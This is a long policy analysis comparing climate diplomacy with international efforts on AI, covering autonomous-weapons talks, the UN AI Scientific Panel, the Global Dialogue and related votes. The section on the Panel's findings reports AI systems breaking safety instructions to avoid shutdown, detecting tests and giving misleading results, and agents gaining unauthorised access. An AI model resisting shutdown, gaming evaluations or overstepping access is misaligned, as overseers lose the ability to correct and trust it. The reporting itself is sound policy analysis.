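Global emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), which summarises the yearly report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The difference is too small to show whether emissions have peaked. UNEP also says it is too late to avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming by a significant amount. On the best path it assessed, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then fall, but governments have promised far smaller cuts than this path requires.

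| Year | Cut needed, compared with 2025 | Cut if countries keep their latest pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries fully met their pledges. A year earlier, UNEP had estimated 2.3°C if the pledges were met, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than those of any other country.

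The Sunday Times' *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (2025) reports that scientists say national commitments under the treaty have significantly reduced the warming they expect. Cheaper solar panels and electric cars also helped, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement is due to the treaty. But the five-year cycle is slow even when governments follow it, and many don't. Only 64 countries had submitted new pledges before the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, although all pledges were due by September.

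These yearly summits also work by consensus, because governments have never agreed on a voting rule for them. At COP30, in Brazil, the European Union wanted the deal to mention moving away from fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and other Arab countries resisted, and governments left the mention out. A year later, at COP31 in Turkey, the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that didn't explicitly mention fossil fuels, and the summit ended without an overall agreement, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

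Sources in the Turkish presidency gave a different account to Hürriyet Daily News, in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. Under either account, ambitious governments could use the consensus rule to block a weak text but not to pass a stronger one. In UNDP's poll, 72 per cent of people wanted their country to replace fossil fuels quickly.

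### The law students' campaign

In 2019 a class of 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. They founded Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change. Vanuatu, an island state of about 300,000 people, took up the idea in 2021 and recruited other countries. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court for an opinion, as PINA reported in *UN General Assembly votes to seek world court's opinion* (2023). More than 130 states sponsored the request, and none called for a vote.

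The students had found a route that the biggest emitters could not block, because the General Assembly can ask the Court about any legal question and no state can veto the request or the answer.

The Court replied unanimously in July 2025 that states have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, that their Paris pledges must reflect their highest possible ambition, and that governments must regulate the companies under their control. A state that fails in these duties may have to pay for the damage, as Down To Earth's *US opposes, India and 27 nations abstain* explains.

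The opinion isn't binding, but it interprets rules that are, including treaties and customary law (practices that states follow because they regard them as legally required). Customary law applies even to countries outside a treaty, so the United States still has some climate duties after leaving the Paris Agreement. But the Court can't order a country to cut its emissions unless another state brings a case and the Court has jurisdiction over both.

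Judges have used the opinion more than diplomats have. A Dutch court cited it in ruling that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the people of the Dutch Caribbean island of Bonaire, according to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026). At COP30, however, Saudi Arabia called any mention of the opinion in the final texts a "red, red line", The Indian Express reports in *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*.

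In May 2026 Vanuatu asked the General Assembly to endorse the opinion. The United States had urged other governments to make Vanuatu withdraw the resolution, but the Assembly adopted it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against it. The American representative objected to "inappropriate political demands" about fossil fuels, according to The Nation Thailand's *Historic UN vote backs World Court climate ruling*. India abstained, and many of the abstaining countries feared that legal duties derived from a court opinion would disrupt the bargain they had made in the Paris Agreement.

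The campaign took six years to obtain an opinion and has yet to produce a new binding rule. Its method most closely resembles that of the landmine ban, where a small organised group also found a government willing to sponsor its idea. The students did not need a mass movement to do this, though decades of public concern about the climate presumably made it easier for so many governments to sponsor the request.

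### Global citizens' assemblies

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to bring ordinary people from around the world into the climate talks. Its organisers chose 100 places at random, giving densely populated areas a higher chance. Local groups in each place found several candidates, and a second lottery picked 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by age, sex, education and concern about climate change. Members met online, with interpreters, for 68 hours.

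The assembly's members presented a declaration at the COP26 summit in Glasgow that November. In it, they supported the Paris goals and called for countries to share the burden fairly and for laws against severe environmental destruction. António Guterres praised the project, but there is little sign that negotiators used the declaration. The negotiators had settled most of the agenda before the members spoke, and no government had promised to act on the results. Organisers later proposed a permanent global assembly. Brazil's government supported the proposal before hosting COP30, but such assemblies still have no formal role in the UN climate talks.

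Even a president's promise may not be enough to get citizens' proposals adopted. After the yellow vest protests, President Macron invited 150 randomly chosen people to propose climate measures and said he would pass them on "without filter". They proposed 149. He rejected three immediately, the government weakened others, and the members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Officials evidently found it easy to set aside proposals that had no organisation to defend them.

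### Which causes of delay AI shares

| Cause of slow climate action | Does advanced AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Each country gains if others make the sacrifice | Yes, and a country may also hope to win a decisive lead |
| Rich companies lobby against limits | Yes |
| American presidents can leave agreements | Yes |
| One state can block decisions made by consensus | Only if governments choose a forum with that rule |
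| Limits raise ordinary people's bills | Much less directly |
| Nearly every home and business causes the problem | No, since few companies build the most capable systems |
| Rich countries caused most of the past damage | Mostly no, though poorer countries may fear being left behind |

The greatest advantage AI policy has over climate policy is the small number of developers. A government can't cut emissions far without changing how millions of people heat their homes and travel to work, but it could limit the training of the most capable AI systems by regulating a handful of companies. A revolt like the one in France is therefore less likely at first. It would become more likely if people came to depend on each new system, or if they believed that a limit was delaying a cure for their illness.

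Partial success is worth more in climate policy than in AI policy. Every tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do, so weak pledges are better than none. A ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one country ignored it. Five-year pledges would also be too slow for AI.

The students' method may transfer to AI better than the treaty's. Any group of governments could ask the General Assembly to request an opinion from the International Court of Justice on what states must do to prevent their AI companies from harming people abroad. The United States and China could vote against the request but not veto it. The climate opinion took 28 months from request to answer, so governments would have to ask for one on AI well before they needed it.

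## The campaign against autonomous weapons

Campaigners have spent 14 years trying to ban weapons that choose and attack their own targets, making this the longest public campaign about any use of AI. Most governments now say they want international rules. But in November 2026, at the conference where they could have opened treaty negotiations, governments settled for two more years of talks. Russia resisted, and several other military powers didn't want binding rules either.

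Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. It compares what its sensors detect with a preset target description. The user may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose pilot chooses every target isn't autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

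### How the campaign grew

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic brought the subject to public attention in November 2012 with the report *Losing Humanity*. They argued that fully autonomous weapons could not reliably obey the laws of war and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for what the weapons did. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition much like the landmine campaign.

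Governments responded quickly at first. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding principles, including that people must remain responsible for the use of these weapons.

By the 2021 review conference, 68 countries had called for a legal instrument, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference sent the matter back to the experts. A campaign representative called the conference a dead end, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

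The coalition had about 180 member organisations then and has more than 300 now, but it has never brought out crowds like those of the nuclear freeze. Most of its public support shows up only in surveys. Ipsos surveyed people in 28 countries for the campaign in late 2020 and found that about three in five opposed the use of autonomous weapons and about one in five supported it.

Public opposition to autonomous weapons may not be very stable. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop these weapons when they read that other countries might do so. Americans also became much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops. Opponents of a treaty would argue both that other countries might develop autonomous weapons and that using them would protect troops.

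Political promises have not been very stable either. Haber24 notes that new coalition governments in Norway and Germany pledged in 2021 to act on autonomous weapons. By November 2026, Russia had invaded Ukraine, a different coalition governed Germany, and Germany wanted a non-binding agreement.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Klare (2023) explained in *UN to Address Autonomous Weapons Systems* that supporters of a treaty turned to the General Assembly because a majority can decide there. They had already gathered 70 countries behind a joint statement (Stop Killer Robots, *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*). The Assembly's First Committee, where every member state has a seat, has voted on a resolution each autumn since 2023, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

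| Year | Committee: yes–no–abstain | Full Assembly: yes–no–abstain | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on countries' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the experts' draft elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Negotiations on an instrument |

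The majority in the General Assembly has stayed about the same size while its resolutions have asked for more. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports that the 2024 resolution led to the first talks on autonomous weapons open to all states. More than 60 UN members have not joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so they have no vote in its Geneva talks.

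The vote totals have stayed steady, but the loss of United States support is serious. The United States voted for the first resolution, as Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) reported, but in 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. India moved the other way. It voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024, and did neither in 2025.

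Fear of Russia also affected the votes. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, Ukraine abstained in 2024, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all soon announced plans to leave the landmine treaty. Of these five, only Poland abstained again a year later.

The major powers have also resisted a much narrower demand. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted no. Even limits on a use of AI that almost nobody defends may therefore be harder to agree on than they sound.

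In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) appealed for a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026. Guterres wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, recalled in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), member states noted his calls to "conclude" negotiations, but in the 2025 text of the same title they noted his calls to "commence" them.

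### The review conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November with draft elements of an agreement that the Dutch chair of the expert group had been revising since 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, and a year later more than 70 said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reported, but it left open whether the result would be binding.

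The need for consensus had also weakened the draft text. In September, American and Russian delegates in Geneva spent about 15 hours amending a UN draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open negotiations and wanted a treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch made the same request in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

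On the first day, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so delegates had to meet informally. Excélsior reports that Russia wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. By midweek, 98 countries had backed a binding instrument, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' update *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On Thursday, Russian delegates demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

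Delegates reached a deal just before 5 a.m. on Saturday. Russia had done most of the blocking. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats said the Russians had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. But the United States would not commit to a binding treaty, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Iran, which had abstained in the Assembly three weeks earlier, said they supported a new protocol or were open to one.

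### What "elaborate" commits states to

The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. A mandate to "elaborate" can produce a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. However, that mandate specified a convention, while the one on autonomous weapons does not specify a legal form.

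The expert group will write a text and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that the parties will then choose a binding document, a non-binding one or a combination. In 2028, any party can still object to the text or its legal status. Until then, no government has to stop developing or using the weapons.

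The new mandate is still stronger than the old one, which only let the experts prepare "elements" of an instrument. Thöni and Nakamitsu both called it a "significant achievement", although Nakamitsu also described it as a "glass half full or half empty", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Brazil's ambassador complained that "diplomats are very slow". A treaty is still possible, but the conference did not change the position of any government that opposes one.

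### The case against a binding treaty

American officials argued in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law already requires and encourage responsible behaviour. They also pointed to the precision of autonomous weapons. A weapon that identifies a military vehicle more accurately than a frightened soldier could save civilian lives, and the Assembly has recognised that new technologies might sometimes protect civilians better. Other governments say existing law is enough because it forbids attacks on civilians and requires armies to take precautions.

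The ICRC replies that these laws are hard to obey when nobody can predict a weapon's effects. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and to restrict the rest. The American argument would be more persuasive if a non-binding agreement were quick to negotiate, but the United States wanted five years to negotiate one.

Russia doesn't want to restrict its weapons in advance. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, it also argued in 2023 that the Assembly's resolution was meant to undermine the Geneva expert group. The United States opposed a parallel process that year too, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Keeping the talks in a single forum with all the main military powers is sensible if they negotiate there, but Russia's conduct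 in 2026 makes its concern for the Geneva talks hard to believe.

China says it will support a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this calculated ambiguity. China can appear more cooperative than the United States without accepting any limits, at least while Russia and the United States keep a treaty from nearing agreement.

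### Why a large majority has not been enough

The consensus rule is the most obvious obstacle. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, also relaying The Guardian, reports that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A 2003 protocol requires countries to clear explosives left behind by war, but it doesn't ban a weapon. The consensus rule also protects governments that would rather not object openly. Britain, France and Germany neither opposed the Assembly's 2025 resolution nor abstained on it. As long as Russia was blocking a treaty, they didn't have to decide whether to join one.

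Even if Russia had given way, the weapons' military value would still have been a problem. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. These drones are also relatively cheap to make. Many generals thought they could do without landmines, which were old weapons, but armies expect to need more autonomous weapons.

Governments also disagree about what they would be banning. Iran and Turkey complained in 2023 that there was no agreed definition. A broad definition could cover systems that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which few people want to give up. A treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons could miss the most widespread military use of AI, software that suggests targets for a person to approve. Prompt Media warns against confusing autonomous weapons with two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, which the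 Israeli army used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Yet people who approve such suggestions too quickly may exercise little real control.

It's also hard to show who the victims are. A UN panel reported in 2021 that the first autonomous drone attack might have happened in Libya. Activists say such drones have since struck in a few conflicts, but they aren't yet widely used, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Public information rarely shows how involved a person was in a particular strike. Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to survivors, but someone wounded by a drone usually can't tell whether it had a pilot.

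The campaign is therefore broad and organised, but there is little sign that the issue matters much to voters. No government appears to have feared losing an election over autonomous weapons, and the Russian government, which did the most to block progress, has the least to fear from its voters. Pressure in democracies could still matter, because Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are among the countries whose participation would make a treaty worth having.

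### Taking the talks elsewhere

After the failure of 2021, Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, urged committed countries to start a separate process like those that banned landmines and cluster bombs. Stop Killer Robots also suggested a treaty among willing states, which would put pressure on the others. By November 2026 Coyle was at Human Rights Watch and asking the CCW for a one-year mandate. The campaigners had returned to a forum they once called a dead end, presumably because the experts' text was nearly ready and all five permanent members of the Security Council are parties to the CCW.

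The General Assembly could open negotiations by a vote, as it did for the nuclear ban with only 113 countries in favour. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that governments can agree a treaty in 15 months. But fewer countries support binding rules than the 163 votes of October 2026 suggest. The 98 countries that backed such rules in Geneva are a better guide to who might sign. The CCW's smaller membership explains some of the difference, but not the reluctance of Britain, France and Germany.

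Leaving Geneva would probably mean negotiating without Russia and the United States, and perhaps without China. The treaty's members would promise not to use autonomous weapons while their enemies could still use them. Countries close to Russia might refuse to join, or leave when they felt threatened, as five did with the landmine ban. Cheating would also be easier, because a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one without changing how it looks.

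Such a treaty would still restrain its members' armies, and it could discourage companies from selling the weapons. It might also be useful as a threat. If supporters promised to leave the Geneva talks in 2028 unless the parties agreed on binding rules, the military powers would have to choose between helping to write a treaty and having one written without them. The threat would work only if they thought a treaty made without them would hurt them, but neither Russia nor the United States has suffered much from staying out of the landmine ban.

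## What the United Nations has done on AI

UN members have set up a scientific panel and a yearly forum on AI, but neither can regulate anything. Experts proposed both bodies, and diplomats created them without the support of a mass movement. In July 2026 the panel's scientists warned that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. Since then the United States has rejected "global governance" of AI, China has accused its rivals of seeking a monopoly, and many poorer countries have asked mainly for a share of the technology.

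### How the Panel and the Dialogue came about

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened a temporary group of advisers on AI. In their final report in 2024, they proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a single resolution establishing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

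| Body | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Review existing research in a yearly report; write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses; update the General Assembly up to twice a year | Set rules, enforce standards, prescribe policy or cover military AI |
| Global Dialogue | Bring governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together to compare practices and look for common ground | Regulate or enforce |

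The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list in February 2026, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* gives the result as 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine was worried about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

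According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), the American representative said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." She feared that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies and complained that the Panel's selection had not been transparent. The Panel has no authority over AI, so the United States was not ceding any. The worry about ceding authority is more plausible over a longer period, because expert panels on the ozone layer also began by reviewing the science, and governments relied on their reviews each time they tightened the limits on CFCs.

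### The Panel's findings on risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, ten months after the resolution that created the panel. Its members wrote that researchers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to prevent a shutdown. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and giving misleading results, so good scores are weaker evidence of safety.

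Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some companies now hold back models that exceed an internal danger threshold, but outsiders don't verify the thresholds. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which are independently tested, and concludes that assurance about AI largely depends on "developer goodwill".

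AI also increasingly helps to build AI. Agents have outperformed human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours, but did worse on eight-hour tasks. Panel members noted that these results were already out of date and that newer systems were probably better. Some forecasters expect AI's help to speed up progress, which would leave less time to work out how to control the systems.

All of this creates what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make expensive decisions, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. When Guterres presented the report, his message to governments was "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

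The Panel's greatest value to a public campaign is probably its independence. Critics say rich donors, or companies advertising their own power, are behind the alarm about AI. Those charges are harder to make against 40 scientists and other experts from every region. Some members have worked in the private sector, but all must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN officials don't review their findings. The Panel includes two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, who broadly agreed on the report, though none had to endorse every point. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, went further in a statement released by the United Nations (2026). He said science can't currently rule out catastrophic harm as AI becomes more capable.

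The Panel reviews existing research, so it depends on what companies publish and what outside researchers can find out. It can still respond to events fairly quickly. By September it had published a brief on misaligned AI agents that covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Panel lacks one advantage the ozone panels had, an existing agreement among governments on how to turn new findings into binding limits.

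### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments discussed the Panel's report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting came close to UN scale, at least in attendance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 organisations.

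The organisers also received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has few engineers and unreliable electricity may reasonably see superintelligence as a problem for later.

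The two co-chairs, the ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It lists four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
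- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these points, and none of them limits the most capable systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes this to a tension in the Dialogue's design, since including every country makes the forum legitimate but makes it harder to agree on anything specific. Protecting children stood out as a shared concern and would be a popular place to start, though it would not restrict the most capable systems either.

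The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, ten months after the first, and its co-chairs are supposed to seek common understandings on the main priorities. The Panel cites a finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 2.7 to 5.7 times as long between one two-day meeting and the next.

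### Ordinary citizens at the Dialogue

The Dialogue brings governments together with representatives of universities, companies, civil society and technical bodies, so an ordinary citizen could take part only by belonging to one of these organisations or persuading one to speak for them. The written submissions came only from those who knew about the consultation and had the time and interest to respond, so they can't replace a survey. They may overstate public concern about safety, since people who worry about AI are more likely to write.

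Campaign groups can speak for some citizens, but those seeking a pause or ban on advanced AI have few members in most countries. A global assembly of randomly chosen citizens, like the one that met before the 2021 climate summit, could give negotiators a better idea of what people want. To have more influence than the 2021 assembly, it would have to finish before the Dialogue's co-chairs chose their priorities, so there is very little time to hold one before May 2027.

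### The Security Council meeting

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. Leaders can mention AI without committing to anything, but probably few subjects have risen so quickly on the diplomatic agenda.

On 23 September, France, as president of the Security Council, convened a ministerial briefing on advanced AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a possible loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

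France argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI spreads expertise that people can use for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons. That argument could support a finding of a threat to the peace, which would let the Council order sanctions. Microsoft's Frederick Humphries later told the Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack is now under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). His figure supports the French argument. But the United States and China can each veto a Council decision to act on such briefings.

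### The American and Chinese cases

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Over the year, American officials have objected that authoritarian governments could use international bodies to spread surveillance and control, and that the Scientific Panel oversteps the UN's mandate. President Trump gave a more practical reason in his UN speech, saying that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to the Russian news site CNews.

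The United States objects more to the UN's role than to talks themselves, since it agreed with China that same month on a separate channel for AI incidents. It isn't clear that American voters share this objection, given how highly they ranked international scientific organisations in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called in the Council for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. He argued that opponents of this approach were helping "some major powers" (apparently the United States) to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. China wants the UN at the centre of these discussions and wants developing countries to have wider access to AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping them acquire it, with the support of 140 countries, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

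Each government's argument suits its position in the industry. The United States has most of the computing power and so the most to lose from shared rules, while China, in second place, gains if the rules slow the United States down. Both arguments still have some basis, since authoritarian governments do seek influence at the UN and a few companies in two countries do dominate the technology. China's willingness to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would be a better test of its sincerity than any speech.

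### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and campaign groups took part, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

Guterres made two requests there, one much more ambitious than the other. In Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, he asks governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. But in his call from Bridgetown itself, he asked them only "to begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments could meet the second request and still have no framework at the end of 2027.

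HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the proposed framework as a structure that would help each country build its own safety institutions. The framework is not a treaty or a regulation. Governments would compare AI systems by similar methods, use the same terms and learn from each other's serious accidents. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that Guterres wanted countries to be able to test AI under local conditions and did not expect one model to suit them all.

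This would be weaker than even the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was at least a treaty. Common testing methods would still be useful, because countries can't enforce a limit on dangerous AI unless they agree on how to recognise it.

News reports from the summit name no government that has committed to the framework, and the summit's organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The meeting ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) quotes Mottley as saying that participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most capable models under human control. By then, Norway and Finland had issued a call for control of such models, and France had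 issued one on AI security. Both calls had named signatories.

### The vote on Russia's resolution

The day after the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted on a Russian draft about the Panel and the Dialogue. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and calls for protecting human rights. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and asks for wider access for developing countries.

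The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour, the Russian site Nakanune reports. EconoTimes, which summarises the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, but Russian outlets give 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution that day, so it may have copied the wrong figure. However, 184 and 183 countries took part in two other votes at the meeting, and those totals fit 47 abstentions (183 countries) better than 42 (178 countries).

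The draft passed because abstentions don't count, but its 79 votes were only 58 per cent of the yes and no votes. Questions of peace and security need two thirds in the full Assembly, where the same votes would have left the sponsors 12 short of the 91 they needed. The Assembly was due to take up the resolution in December. Every member state also has a seat on the committee, so the Assembly result should be similar unless some governments change their minds.

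Most of the stated objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. That process was probably the review of the Global Digital Compact planned for 2027. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also called their concerns mainly procedural, and Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus. The United States also objected to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them all equally.

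Russia's representative, Dmitry Chumakov, called the procedural complaints pretexts for delay and said the real disagreement was about sharing technology and paying for development. He has an interest in saying so, but the American objection suggests he was partly right. Russia's authorship of the text must have mattered too. The Panel's American critics had warned in February about authoritarian influence, and nine months later Russia, Belarus and North Korea sponsored a text on how the Panel should work.

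### What developing countries want

The 57 countries that voted no included Switzerland and Paraguay as well as the United States and its closest allies. The countries in favour included several of the largest developing ones, and their explanations show that they had reasons beyond siding with Russia. Mexico voted yes but insisted that everyone respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in creating AI and writing its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

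Zambia's complaint would be the cheapest to address. Rich governments could pay for delegates' travel and for experts to advise them before May 2027, which would cost very little compared with a single large data centre. The Panel cites UN trade officials who say that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, are not involved in the major discussions on AI governance. It would be hard to persuade their parliaments to accept a treaty that these countries had no part in writing.

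Computing power would cost much more. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of access. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres that help countries build AI skills, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for more. An AI fund might attract governments as the ozone fund attracted China and India, but only if donors were willing to share control of it.

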